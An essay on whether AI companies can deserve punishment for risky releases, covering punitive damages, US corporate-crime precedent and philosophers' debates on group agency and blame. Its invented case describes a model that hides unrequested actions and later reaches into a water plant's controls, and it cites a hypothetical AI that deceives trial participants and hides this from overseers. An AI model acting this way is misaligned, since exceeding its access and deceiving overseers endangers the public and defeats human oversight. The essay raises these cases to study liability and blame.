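# Can a company deserve punishment for the risks it takes in developing AI?

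## What it means to punish a company for AI risk that harmed no one

Corporate punishment penalizes a company itself, apart from any consequences for the people who work for it. In the United States, a company can be tried for a crime and fined. A jury in a civil suit can also make it pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation to punish the defendant and deter others. Some legal scholars now propose punitive damages for companies that take too great a risk in building and releasing advanced AI systems, even if no disaster follows. Critics reply that a company has no mind to blame, and that its shareholders, employees and customers would end up paying.

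The dispute over whether companies can deserve punishment is older than AI. Many people see criminal law as a moral institution, but a company does not at first seem capable of moral wrongdoing. In *Making Sense of Corporate Criminals*, the business-law scholar W. Robert Thomas (2019) uses the term "extension puzzle" for the problem of justifying a moral practice's application to something that seems not to be a moral agent. He distinguishes legal persons from moral agents, which people often conflate. A legal person is anything that can take part in a legal practice. A company qualifies because its managers can learn what the law forbids and bring its conduct into line. A moral agent has some richer standing that makes it an appropriate target of praise and blame. Philosophers disagree about what that standing requires, so the fact that a company is a legal person does not settle whether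 it is a moral agent.

### An invented laboratory

Imagine a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before it releases a new model, its safety team runs tests and finds that the model sometimes takes steps nobody asked for and then hides them. The team writes to the chief executive, describes what could go wrong and advises a three-month delay. The chief executive sends the board a two-page summary. The board approves the release on schedule because a competitor is about to launch.

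Four months later, while a contractor that maintains equipment for water utilities is using the model, the model gets into the control system of one town's treatment plant and switches off the pumps for an hour. Nobody falls ill, but the utility spends $400,000 on repairs and overtime. Engineers for the laboratory and the utility reconstruct the event and agree on the main point, that the model also had access to the chemical dosing controls at plants serving several million people and could easily have caused a disaster there.

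Punishing the laboratory could also affect other people. About a third of its shares have changed hands since the release, and a teachers' pension fund bought its holding only a month before the incident. Members of the safety team own stock options, which lose value when the company does. Hospitals and schools have built the model into their daily work and would pay more if its price rose.

### Compensation, price, order and punishment

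The utility can recover its $400,000 by suing in tort, the branch of civil law that covers wrongs other than breach of contract. This money is compensation, so the amount is set by the victim's loss. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Weil, a law professor at Touro University, explains that in theory compensation leaves victims indifferent between being injured and paid and never being injured. Compensation need not involve blame. Under strict liability, the rule for unusually dangerous activities, a person must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off someone's hand.

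Charging a company for a risk is different from punishing it. When a laboratory releases a risky model, some of the risk falls on people who had no part in the sale. Economists call this a negative externality, and their textbook remedy is to make whoever creates the risk bear its cost, for example through a tax. A company that pays the tax and releases the model has done nothing wrong, any more than a driver who pays duty on petrol. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, doubts that a tax would work for AI. He argues that economists can roughly estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, but nobody can do the same for a particular decision by an AI laboratory.

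A court or regulator could also order the laboratory to change its conduct, for example by withdrawing the model or letting the safety team report directly to the board. Such an order may be expensive to obey, but its purpose is to prevent the next incident. In principle, a company that had done nothing wrong but had built something dangerous might face the same kind of order.

To punish someone is to deliberately impose something unwelcome on them because of a wrong they did, and to condemn them for it. The amount of a penalty alone doesn't show whether it is a punishment or a price, and a penalty can change from one into the other. Laroia and Slaiman (2026), in *Settlement Wins Against Big Tech Should Underwrite Digital Resilience Funds*, argue that the largest technology companies absorb even record penalties as a cost of doing business. If they are right, penalties that legislators meant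 as punishment have become prices.

Exxon had to make several of these payments after the wreck of the *Exxon Valdez*. In March 1989 the tanker's captain, Joseph Hazelwood, who had been drinking, left the bridge shortly before a difficult turn, and the ship ran onto a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), Exxon spent about $2.1 billion on the cleanup and agreed to pay at least $900 million towards restoring natural resources. It pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid a $25 million fine and $100 million in restitution. A civil jury then awarded commercial fishermen $287 million in compensation. In a separate phase of the trial, the same jury set punitive damages of $5,000 against Hazelwood and $5 billion against Exxon. An appeals court cut Exxon's punitive damages to $2.5 billion, and the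 Supreme Court cut them again to $507.5 million, equal to the total compensation.

Punitive damages are an odd form of punishment because the money goes to a private plaintiff. Encarnacion (2022), in *Resilience, Retribution, and Punitive Damages*, observes that the usual aims of punishment and deterrence do not explain why the victim should receive the money instead of the state, which is why critics call it a windfall. Juries still award punitive damages against technology companies. Longe (2026), in *A Bonanza for Lawyers, a Raw Deal For Teens*, a hostile account of recent verdicts, reports that Los Angeles jurors found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their social media platforms and ordered $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages.

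### Desert, culpability and recklessness

Retributivists hold that punishment needs a wrongdoer who deserves it, and that desert both justifies the punishment and limits it. Desert is what someone merits for what they did, regardless of any good effects of giving it to them. Jailing an innocent man might deter a hundred thieves, but a retributivist would still call it wrong. Someone who cares only about deterrence would need a less direct objection.

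The retributivist Michael Moore, whom Thomas quotes, says criminal law should punish "all and only those who are morally culpable". If a company as such cannot be culpable, "only" rules out fining it, however useful the fine would be. A retributivist would object for the same reason if the fine really fell on a pension fund that had no part in the decision. If the laboratory is culpable, though, "all" makes it unjust to require only that it pay for repairs.

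Retributivists also think the severity of a punishment should match the wrong, which depends partly on culpability, the degree to which an agent is to blame for an act given what it knew, intended or disregarded. Someone who sets out to poison a town is more culpable than someone who sees the danger and carries on regardless, who in turn is more culpable than someone who carelessly never notices it. The middle case is recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Lawyers could dispute every part of that definition at the laboratory's trial. The safety team was conscious of the risk but did not make the decision, and the board made it based on two pages. A small chance of an enormous disaster may or may not count as substantial, and the laboratory would surely argue that the model's benefits justified the risk.

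### What US courts settled in 1909

Lawyers usually trace the federal rule on corporate crime to the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was usually 23 cents per 100 pounds. Its traffic managers secretly agreed to refund part of the charge, lowering it to 18 cents, to keep a Detroit dealer from shipping its sugar by water. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime and treated an employee's act on the job as the railroad's own. The trial court fined the company $108,000 and its assistant traffic manager $6,000.

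The railroad's lawyers argued, as critics of corporate punishment still do, that fining a company for its managers' crime takes property from every stockholder and so punishes the innocent for the guilty. Justice Day, writing for the Court, reasoned mainly from necessity and did not claim that the stockholders deserved punishment. He wrote that companies carried on nearly all interstate commerce, and that the laws against rebates had failed while only individuals faced punishment. The railroad profited from the rebates and could act only through its agents, so he saw no reason not to treat their knowledge and purposes as the railroad's own. He also quoted a treatise writer who argued that a company that can level mountains and run trains over them can intend to do so, and can act "as well viciously as virtuously".

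The Elkins Act contained an attribution rule, which determines whose acts and states of mind count as the company's. A judge can apply such a rule without deciding whether the company had a purpose in the ordinary sense, which is why the 1909 decision settled much of the law but little of the philosophy. Thomas adds that 1909 is a conventional date, because the Supreme Court had accepted that companies could commit crimes three years earlier in *Hale v. Henkel*, and several states had accepted this before the Court did. Federal courts have followed the 1909 ruling ever since. John Hasnas (2010) argues in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz* that it is a serious mistake, because convicting a company for its employees' crimes contradicts the ethical values at the heart of Anglo-American criminal law.

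The rules for punitive damages are less settled. In 1893, sixteen years before it upheld the railroad's criminal fine, the U.S. Supreme Court said in another railway case that an employer owes compensation for an employee's intentional wrong, but not punitive damages if the employer had no part in the intent. Later, in the Exxon case, the Court split equally on whether a shipowner owes punitive damages for a managing employee's recklessness. The tie left in place the lower court's ruling that it does, but set no precedent.

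### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil proposes making AI developers pay punitive damages for uninsurable risk, the risk of harm so large that neither the company nor its insurers could pay for it. Because no court could collect full damages for a poisoned city, for example, developers would pay after a near miss, an event that did little or no harm but could easily have been a catastrophe. The award would reflect the expected cost of that catastrophe.

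Weil told Filan that existing insurance policies tend to cover losses only up to around $10 billion. His example of a near miss is an AI system that runs a clinical trial, deceives people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. The participants suffer badly and sue, but a system that could deceive so well might have waited for a chance to do something far worse. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk for that February in which Weil would argue for such damages alongside strict liability and compulsory insurance. The scheme needs a plaintiff, so if the laboratory's model had posed the same risk but caused no harm, there would be no loss to sue over. Weil counts a shortage of small accidents among the ways in which liability could fail.

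US courts ordinarily reserve punitive damages for malice, recklessness or something close to them. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, expects that plaintiffs could seldom prove either in a case about AI, so he wants punitive damages to be available without such proof. This would make the payment less like a punishment and more like a price. A laboratory whose staff had taken every reasonable precaution could still owe it, and the sum would depend on the size of the risk, not the degree of blame. Weil accepts this because he aims to make developers bear the cost of the risks they create. A retributivist who wants the laboratory to pay the same sum has to show that it did wrong.

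### Where people part company

People may object to punishing the laboratory for different reasons. Some deny that a company can deserve blame at all. On this view, the chief executive and each director can deserve blame, but "the laboratory" is shorthand for what such people do together.

Others accept that companies can be reckless but doubt that this one was. Perhaps the summary left out the worst findings, or perhaps the board weighed the warning honestly and reached a defensible view. The answer depends a good deal on the rule for attributing an individual's recklessness to the company. The judge in the Exxon case told jurors that a manager's recklessness on the job is the company's recklessness, so once they found Hazelwood reckless, they had little left to decide about Exxon. Without that instruction, they would have had to look at the company's own conduct. Hazelwood's superiors knew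 that he had been through alcohol treatment, and Exxon offered no evidence that it monitored him afterwards.

People also disagree about how much luck should matter. If blame depends on what people knew and chose, it makes no difference that the model stopped at the pumps, but if blame depends partly on results, a small loss calls for a small penalty. US courts have gone some way towards the first position. In *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp* (1993), the US Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme had put millions of dollars at stake. The opinion gives the example, reproduced in the law firm Shernoff's *Punishing Patterns of Misconduct*, of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and by chance breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. But TXO had set out to cheat its partner of royalties, so the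 decision is weaker support for punishing a laboratory whose managers hoped that nothing would happen.

A penalty on a company can also fall on owners who did nothing wrong. In an 1818 case that the U.S. Supreme Court discussed in its Exxon opinion, the crew of a private warship plundered a neutral vessel. Justice Story made the ship's owners compensate the victims but refused to add punitive damages, because the owners had neither directed the crime nor approved of it. The pension fund that bought into the laboratory after the release is at least as innocent as those owners.

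An engineer on the safety team could believe that the laboratory was reckless, that its luck is no excuse, and that it is as blameworthy as any person, but still oppose a large fine because the pension fund and the hospitals would pay it. A philosopher who thinks that only people can deserve blame might agree with her about the recklessness and the luck, but want the chief executive in court and only $400,000 from the laboratory. A director might accept that companies can deserve blame but insist that the board acted reasonably on what it saw. An economist with no opinion about what the laboratory deserves could want it to pay far more than any of them would ask, so that a three-month delay looks cheap next time.

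## The view that a company is an agent and can deserve blame

The jury in the *Exxon Valdez* case punished both Captain Hazelwood and the company he worked for. Some philosophers think a jury can be right to blame the company as well as the man, and to mean it literally. They believe a company can be a group agent, an organisation that forms judgments and aims distinct from those of any one member and acts on them. If such an agent can also recognise what is wrong with an action and choose against it, they see no reason to excuse it just because it is made up of people.

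Defenders of corporate blame do not have to believe in a group soul. Thomas divides theories of moral agency into two traditions. Rationalists hold that a moral agent needs mental abilities, such as understanding reasons, which an intelligent alien could also have. Followers of the philosopher P. F. Strawson hold that it needs emotional responses too. Defenders of corporate blame work mostly in the rationalist tradition, and critics often reply that a company cannot feel guilt.

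### How a board's vote becomes a company's act

The philosopher Peter French made the modern case in a 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person". He thought that anything that can act intentionally is a candidate for blame, and he located a company's intentions in its "corporate internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which shows who holds which position and who answers to whom, and recognition rules, which usually come from the company's basic policies and determine which decisions count as the company's. French held that when people in the right positions make a decision by the right procedure and in line with policy, the company makes it too.

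French imagined three executives at Gulf Oil deciding whether the company would join a uranium cartel. They read many reports from their subordinates and vote to join. Each may have private reasons, but Gulf's reason comes from its policies. Similarly, one director of the invented laboratory may have approved the release to protect a bonus, and another because the chairman wanted it. If the laboratory's policy is to keep up with its competitors, French would say that it released the model for that reason. If an engineer had published the model without permission, the same software would have reached the same users, but the laboratory would not have released it.

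However, a decision structure is easy to invent. Anyone can draw up a chart that lists two strangers as subordinates and write a policy that permits vandalism, but if that person then breaks a window, the strangers have not taken part. Critics also pointed out that companies often do not make decisions the way their charts describe. French's defenders can answer both points by counting only the rules that people actually follow. If the laboratory's chart shows the safety team reporting to the board, but everyone knows that the team's findings reach the board only through the chief executive's summary, then the summary is part of how the laboratory decides.

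French first concluded that companies are full moral persons, but later claimed only that they are moral actors. Even this weaker claim needs more support than he gave in 1979. The corporate decision structure he described may explain how a company acts for a reason, but a company could do that without being able to recognize that the reason was bad.

### Pettit's conditions for responsibility

Philip Pettit's "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007) lists three conditions that any agent, human or corporate, must meet to be fit to be held responsible. Value relevance means the agent faces a choice between options that differ morally. Value judgment means it has the understanding and evidence to judge which option is better. Value sensitivity means it has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgment. An agent that meets all three can deserve praise or blame for what it does.

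The laboratory clearly meets the condition of value relevance. It could have released the model on schedule or waited three months, and waiting would have spared other people some of the risk. The competitor's launch made waiting expensive, but the laboratory could still have done it.

Value judgment is harder to establish. Pettit excuses an agent that does wrong out of ignorance that is not its own fault. The laboratory's lawyers could argue that the directors had only a two-page summary and did not know how bad the findings were. But if the agent is the laboratory, it cannot easily claim blameless ignorance, because its safety team had the findings and had already judged that the release was too dangerous. This answer treats the safety team and the board as parts of one agent, which some critics deny.

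The remaining condition, value sensitivity, depends on whether the safety team's warning could have changed the decision. If the laboratory had postponed an earlier model after a similar report, it evidently had the necessary control and failed to use it. If the terms of a loan fixed every launch date, so that no report had ever delayed one, the laboratory would have had much less control. Pettit's condition would then seem to excuse it, at least in part, because it had organized itself badly. A retributivist could reply that the laboratory is still to blame because it had control when it agreed to the loan. A drunk driver is likewise to blame even if he has little control at the wheel, because he had control when he started drinking.

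Pettit thinks that people often make others fit for responsibility by treating them as if they already were, as parents do with children, and that society can do the same with companies. This may be a good reason to blame a badly organized company, but it concerns the effects of blaming, so a retributivist could not use it to justify punishing a company that did not yet deserve it.

Some people object that a company has no mind and so cannot meet these conditions. Pettit replies that people expect too much of minds. He denies that a single self inside each human being gives the orders. In his view, a person, like a company, is made of many systems that pull in different directions, and behaves consistently only with effort. He thinks that anything organized to pursue goals in light of its beliefs, and to respond to reasons, has a mind, whatever it is made of.

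### A release that every member judged unsafe

A skeptic could accept all this and still treat "the laboratory judged" as shorthand. Thomas compares scholars who use corporate intentions in this way to economists, who model a household as if it were a single agent without denying that it consists of individuals. Christian List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. They build on a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts with several judges. Pettit calls the general version the discursive dilemma.

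Suppose that the laboratory sets up a panel of three people, Adams, Brandt and Chen, to decide on its next release. By company policy, a model is safe to release if its testing was adequate, its risk is within limits and its containment is reliable, and otherwise it is not. The panel votes like this:

| | Testing adequate? | Risk within limits? | Containment reliable? | Safe to release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
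| Adams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Brandt | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Chen | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one. If the panel votes on the premises and applies the policy to the results, the laboratory releases a model that all three members judged unsafe. If members vote directly on the release, the panel rejects it, even though the policy and the majority votes on the premises together require it.

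Every member can reject the release while every premise passes only if there are at least three premises. Each member who rejects the release must vote "no" on at least one premise, so there must be at least as many "no" votes as members. A premise that passes has "no" votes from fewer than half of the members, so two passing premises cannot have enough "no" votes between them. Longer checklists give the problem more ways to arise. It also doesn't require an unusual pattern of votes. Three people can vote yes or no on three premises in 512 ways, and all three premises pass in 64 of them. In 42 of those 64, most of the panel rejects the release, and in six the whole panel does. Real panels would probably have this problem less often than these counts suggest, because people who read the same test results tend to agree.

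List and Pettit also proved that a better way of counting votes will not solve the problem in general. They wanted a rule for turning members' judgments on connected questions into judgments of the group. The rule had to work whatever consistent opinions each member holds, and always produce a complete and consistent set of judgments for the group. It also had to give every member equal weight, and settle every question in the same way by looking only at the votes on that question. No rule can meet all these requirements. A panel that votes only on the premises fails the last one, because it ignores its members' opinions on the release itself.

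The laboratory has a reason to accept that drawback. If it refused the release after declaring the testing, risk and containment satisfactory, it could not explain its decision to a customer or a regulator. The problem is worse if the panel votes on testing in March, risk in April and containment in May, and the laboratory publishes each result. By June it must either release the model or retract something it has told the public. Pettit thinks holding a group to its word is central to treating it as an agent. His *Five elements of group agency* (2023) describes a group agent as one whose organization enables it to make and honour commitments.

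The judgment that the model is safe therefore belongs to the laboratory in a fairly clear sense. No member holds it, and someone who knew only what each member thought about the release would predict the opposite. But it comes entirely from nine votes and a rule. List and Pettit accept this. They say that a group's attitudes supervene on those of its members, which means that the group's attitudes cannot change unless something changes among the members. A spreadsheet could apply the same rule to the same votes without deserving blame for the result, so Pettit still needs his conditions for responsibility to show that the laboratory is to blame.

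The dilemma doesn't excuse the panel either. Once the votes are in, Adams can point out that none of them thinks the model is safe, and they can agree to stop. If all three see this and keep quiet, each has done something wrong. Alexander and Morley (2021) argue in *Accounting for groups* that List and Pettit's requirements for a voting rule neither describe how groups usually reach judgments nor set standards that groups in general ought to meet. They also studied a powerful international regulatory board and could explain its departures from the requirements by looking at its individual members. The laboratory's original decision can be explained the same way, since its directors simply agreed to release the model. The dilemma makes it possible for a company to hold a judgment that its members reject, but someone who blames the laboratory for that release needs other evidence.

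### When the blame on individuals falls short

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran it. Prosecutors later charged the company with manslaughter, but the case collapsed because the law required a guilty individual senior enough to stand for the company. Pettit uses the disaster to argue for blaming companies as well as their members. He argues that without corporate responsibility, people could combine to do serious harm while each had a good excuse. This would leave a responsibility gap, in which the blame owed to individuals adds up to less than the wrong seems to call for.

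The laboratory's decision might leave such a gap. Perhaps the chief executive cut the warning to two pages only because every board item gets two pages, and the directors relied on the summary, as directors usually do. Each of them may deserve some blame, but perhaps not enough for a decision that put millions of people at risk.

Pettit separates two ways in which a person can be responsible for what a group does. Enactor responsibility is for one's own part in it, so the chief executive has more of it than a junior engineer. Member responsibility is for what the group does as a group, and all members share it equally. He denies that this counts the same wrong twice. The directors answer for how they voted, and the company answers for being organized so that a serious warning could be cut to two pages. Members of the safety team would share in the company's blame despite their warning. Pettit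 originally wrote that "nonprotesting" members are complicit, but he later withdrew the word as misleading, because protesting lowers a person's enactor responsibility but does not end their membership.

French and the business ethicist Patricia Werhane had earlier defended a similar idea, that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be passed on to the individuals involved, even in principle. Garrett (1989) calls this unredistributable corporate moral responsibility and rejects the idea. It was a key step in Werhane's argument that companies are moral agents, and French treated it as indirect evidence for the same conclusion.

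French's more cautious use of the gap in blame seems right. People also look for someone to blame after earthquakes, but their disappointment does not make anyone culpable. If a company could not understand or respond to moral reasons, a shortfall in the blame on its members would not make the company blameworthy. But for anyone already convinced that the laboratory meets Pettit's conditions, the gap helps to show why blaming individuals is not enough. If retributivists must punish all who are culpable, as Moore says, then punishing only the chief executive would leave the culpable laboratory unpunished.

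The Dutch philosopher Govert den Hartogh replied to Pettit that people should look harder for responsible individuals. The people who set up an organization and those who keep it going could bear a fair share of responsibility for what it does. Pettit answered that these people can have excuses too. Perhaps a founder introduced the two-page rule when the laboratory had ten employees and made nothing dangerous, and nobody has thought about it since. Den Hartogh could still blame today's managers for never reviewing it, and in a company as small as the laboratory this might account for most of the responsibility that had not been assigned to anyone. Assigning responsibility this way would be harder in an organization where hundreds of people over many years had each made one forgivable mistake.

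### Who belongs to the agent

A critic writing in *Law and Philosophy* in 2023 granted that groups can have beliefs and intentions, but denied that the group agent behind a corporate wrong is usually the company itself. Volkswagen's managers and engineers fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and hid how much the cars polluted, while the workers who installed windshields or served lunch knew nothing about it. If the guilty agent consists only of the managers and engineers, blaming Volkswagen as well adds nothing. If it includes everyone on the payroll, most of its members had no part in the wrong.

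The critic compares a large company to a ship that three pirates have seized, enslaving the crew. While the crew scrubs the deck, the pirates agree to sail south and turn the wheel. The pirates turned the ship, perhaps as a group agent, but the pirates and crew together did not. A philosopher who treats Volkswagen as one agent must explain what connects an assembly worker to the company's managers more closely than the crew is connected to the pirates.

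Pettit suggested that employees commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespersons say. The critic replies that an electrician agrees to do electrical work for pay and has no reason to promise more. French's decision structure relies on employment, but a gardener who trims Volkswagen's trees might be an employee one year and an outside contractor the next, doing the same work for the same managers. The philosopher Michael Bratman counts workers as participants if they act on reasons given by the people in charge and cooperate with the organization's rules, even if they dislike its aims. This description also fits the outside gardener, who needs permission to enter the site and must follow instructions to get paid. The critic concludes that a large company contains several small group agents, made up of managers and the people they recruit, and that prosecutors should stop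 charging companies with crimes.

If the critic is right, the case against the laboratory is weaker. The safety team, which knew about the danger, would be one agent, and the board, which released the model, would be another. Nobody could then combine the team's knowledge with the board's decision and say that the laboratory knowingly took the risk.

Pettit had conceded in 2009, in an exchange with other critics, that some organizations are really a small group of leaders with hired hands. But he saw no reason a hierarchy must be like that. In a block of flats, an elected committee may make decisions for the owners, but these count as the whole group's only if they still stand after a period in which any owner can object. Even an owner who never opens the letter about a decision has played a small part in it. The deckhands on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* might have been expected to warn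 managers of danger, or could have raised it through their union. On this view, an employee belongs to the group agent if she could influence what it does, even slightly.

In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit proposed a weaker condition. Members need only acquiesce intentionally in the group's guidance, and not always voluntarily. An electrician who disapproves of her employer but needs the wages meets this condition. So does a captive who rows to avoid a whipping, which is a problem for Pettit. He could exclude the captive by also requiring that members have some influence, but that would exclude many factory workers as well. The laboratory's safety team would still qualify, because the laboratory pays it to judge releases and it can report its judgment to the board, even if the process for doing so is poor.

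The philosopher Kendy Hess defends corporate agency without relying on a promise that binds employees together. She argues that a company's commitments show in how it behaves over time, and that they may differ from what any of its people believe or want. Suppose the laboratory pays bonuses for launching on time, limits warnings to two pages and never checks what happened to past ones. It is then committed to speed over caution, even if nobody at the top chose that. In a 2014 article, Hess answered the charge that companies are puppets of the people who run them. She argued that companies act from their own commitments and can respond to reasons, and that this gives them the kind of free will that responsibility requires. Workers can carry out these commitments without sharing them, so it matters less whether they are committed to the company.

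Stephanie Collins argues in *Organizations as Wrongdoers* (2023) that an organization is a material object with its members as parts. This makes it easier to see how a company could act without every member taking part, just as a footballer can score a goal without using her elbow. On this view, Volkswagen could have cheated even though its canteen staff did nothing. But canteen workers, unlike elbows, can object to being punished for what another part did. Collins's view helps to identify who acted, but it does not settle who should bear the consequences.

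The critic's other claim, that blaming a company adds nothing if the agent is only its management, goes too far. In the release panel's case, Adams, Brandt and Chen are each to blame for keeping quiet, while the panel is to blame for judging an unsafe model safe. Blaming every member of a group may therefore leave out something the group did. But this adds blame only for the managing group, and most of the company's money and staff are outside that group. The critic's objection defeats the idea that a whole workforce commits a company's crimes, but it is weaker against the claim that a company acts through the people its working rules empower, which is closer to what French and Hess believe. The critic would still let courts take the cost of managers' wrongs from company funds, because shareholders accept that risk when they invest.

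### After the staff and board have changed

Nineteen years passed between the *Exxon Valdez* spill and the Supreme Court's ruling on punitive damages. Hazelwood, the ship's captain, was the same man throughout, but Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999. An AI laboratory could change even faster. By the time of a trial, the chief executive may have retired, every director may be new and the safety team may work for a competitor.

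French distinguished a crowd, which becomes a different group when its members change, from an organization, which can stay the same. A company's finances also help to keep it together. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit counts companies, clubs, churches and states as agents, and says companies differ from other commercial organizations, such as partnerships, mainly in their asset lock-in. Shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their share of the company's assets. The company keeps its property, contracts and debts when its owners change, and legal liability usually follows all three together. In the United States, a company that absorbs another in a merger generally takes on its liabilities, while one that only buys its assets generally does not.

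But inheriting a debt is different from deserving punishment. A dead man's estate must pay his debts, but nobody thinks his children deserve punishment for his crimes. A retributivist who says the laboratory still deserves punishment has to show that the agent that took the risk still exists. On Hess's account, this depends on whether the commitments that shaped the decision remain. If the new board keeps the bonuses and the two-page limit, the agent that released the model still exists, even though everyone who voted for the release has left.

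French also argued that people judge an agent by how it responds after learning what it has done. Someone who causes harm by accident and then carries on exactly as before can become responsible for that harm as if it had been intended. On this view, if the new directors learn about the water plants and leave the release process unchanged, the laboratory takes on responsibility for the old decision.

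The case is harder if the new board replaces the process, gives the safety team power to stop a launch and changes what it pays people for. Many retributivists think that a criminal who reforms still deserves punishment. But a reformed criminal has the same body and remembers the crime, while a reformed company may have kept only its name, files and bank accounts. Pettit allows that fitness for responsibility comes in degrees, so perhaps a company's desert can also fade by degrees. Companies could not use this to escape blame easily, because a laboratory that dismissed its directors but kept its habits would be as much to blame as before, and one that changed its habits would have done much of what its punishers wanted.

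However, having the same habits is not enough to make two companies the same agent. If the old chief executive and directors started a second laboratory with the same bonuses and two-page limit, it might be just as likely to release a dangerous model, but it would not deserve to be fined for the first laboratory's release.

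## The view that only people can deserve punishment

Some critics think that only human beings can deserve punishment. If they are right, it does not matter whether a laboratory is still the same agent after reforms or changes of staff and ownership. These critics ask what the chief executive and each director did, even if those people now work elsewhere.

These critics give separate arguments, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the rest. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez and the philosopher David Rönnegard deny that companies act in the sense that matters for blame. Amy Sepinwall of the Wharton School thinks that blame makes sense only if its target can feel guilt. The legal scholar Sylvia Rich accepts that companies are moral agents, but argues that they cannot be punished, because punishment involves suffering and companies cannot suffer.

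### Only people act

In *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do* (1983), Velasquez argued that responsibility for an act belongs only to the agent who "originated the act in his own body". An act in this sense starts with a person's intention and continues in bodily movements that the same person directly controls. On this view, an AI company cannot originate an act because it has no body. When it releases a model, an engineer decides to type the command and moves her own fingers to do it, and the directors raise their own hands to vote. Once an investigator has listed what each person did and intended, no act remains to attribute to the company.

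This may look too strict, because people often act through others, but Velasquez can accept that a man who pays an arsonist is to blame for the fire. The man handed over the money himself, intending the fire. A company performs no such act itself, because some person physically carries out everything it does, from writing the first memo to releasing the system.

Peter French would answer that one movement can be several actions. A director who raises her hand is also voting, and under the laboratory's rules her vote helps to make the laboratory's decision. Defenders of this idea often add that some statements are true of a company but not of any of its members, for example that it released a model, and conclude that the company must be something separate from them. Velasquez (2003) replied in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* that a core argument of this kind rests on an elementary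 mistake related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. Three people can carry a piano downstairs together although none of them carries it alone, and this doesn't mean there is a fourth mover.

The piano example is a good answer to anyone who infers what companies are from the way people talk about them. It is a weaker answer to the case of the release panel, because Adams, Brandt and Chen each thought the model was unsafe, so they did not judge it safe together in the way that movers carry a piano together.

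The philosopher Lars Moen offers a way round this in *Against Corporate Responsibility* (2024). He argues that members have more control over their group's decisions than Pettit allows. The panel approved the testing by two votes to one, so Adams alone could have blocked the release by voting that the testing was inadequate. If he saw where the votes were heading and did nothing, he is to blame for the result. But Adams thought the testing was adequate, so he would have had to misreport his opinion, and he would have had to know how the others would vote. Moen's argument is convincing for three people in a room, but less so for a company in which one department judges the testing in March and another judges the containment in May.

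Velasquez also thinks that defenders of corporate agency misunderstand what it is to act intentionally. Several of them, including Kendy Hess, accept functionalism, the theory that a state counts as a belief or an intention because of what it does, whatever it is made of. If functionalism is right, a company's policies could amount to an intention by steering the company as intentions steer people. Velasquez rejects functionalism, but only in an endnote. In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) granted for the sake of argument that groups can have minds, because he expected philosophers to take a very long time to settle the question. He had once defended corporate agency in an article with William Laufer, whom he says he has not persuaded to change his mind.

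Rönnegard offers a shorter argument for the same conclusion. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Corporations Are Not People Too*, he argues that moral responsibility requires autonomy, and that autonomy requires awareness, because nobody can be the author of a choice without being aware of making it. A corporate structure, he says, has no awareness. He adds that a responsible company would need intentions of its own, yet its members, alone or together, make every decision attributed to it. His example is Goldman Sachs, which paid $550 million for defrauding investors, about 4.1 percent of a year's profits by his count. He argues that no disembodied company had told its managers to steal.

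The point about awareness is not decisive, because a driver on a familiar road can run a red light without being aware of choosing to and still be to blame. Rönnegard could reply that the driver is at least the kind of being that can pay attention, and should have done so.

Rönnegard's other point, that members make all the decisions, is true, and Pettit accepts it. But an intention can come from someone else without belonging only to them. The engineer released the model because the board had approved it, but the intention was still hers, because she could have thought about the order and refused. To show that the laboratory has no intentions of its own, Rönnegard needs to show that it cannot assess what its members propose. Pettit would point to the safety team, the board and the procedure that connects them. Rönnegard would say that this is only people assessing things and passing on the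 results. That reply relies on the thought that real assessment needs a conscious mind, rather than on who made the decision, and someone who does not already share that thought has little reason to be persuaded.

### A company cannot feel guilt

In an October 2021 interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Amy Sepinwall on Blame Emotion and the Corporation*, Sepinwall explains why consciousness should matter. She argues that it makes sense to blame only someone who can feel guilt, and that companies can't because they have no feelings. On this view, Exxon could not feel guilty about the reef, though Hazelwood could. She thinks that criminal law aims, at least in part, to make an offender recognize in a deep, emotional sense that he has done wrong. It also gives victims and everyone else a chance to direct their indignation at him.

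She still wants companies to face the consequences of what they do, and her argument removes one of their protections. A court may punish a human adult to deter others only if that person is guilty. On her account a company is not a moral person, so a court would only have to show that punishing it was likely to deter. She also suggests that it may make sense to damage a company, for example by denying it government contracts, because it is the project of senior managers, who do deserve indignation. This would punish the managers indirectly, but it would also hurt people who do not deserve it.

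The philosopher David Shoemaker was living in New Orleans in April 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started an oil spill that lasted months. In *Blameworthy but Unblamable* (2019), he recalls that everyone was angry with BP but could not work out where to direct the anger. Many people boycotted BP's petrol stations, but BP had sold them years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them, and the anger soon faded.

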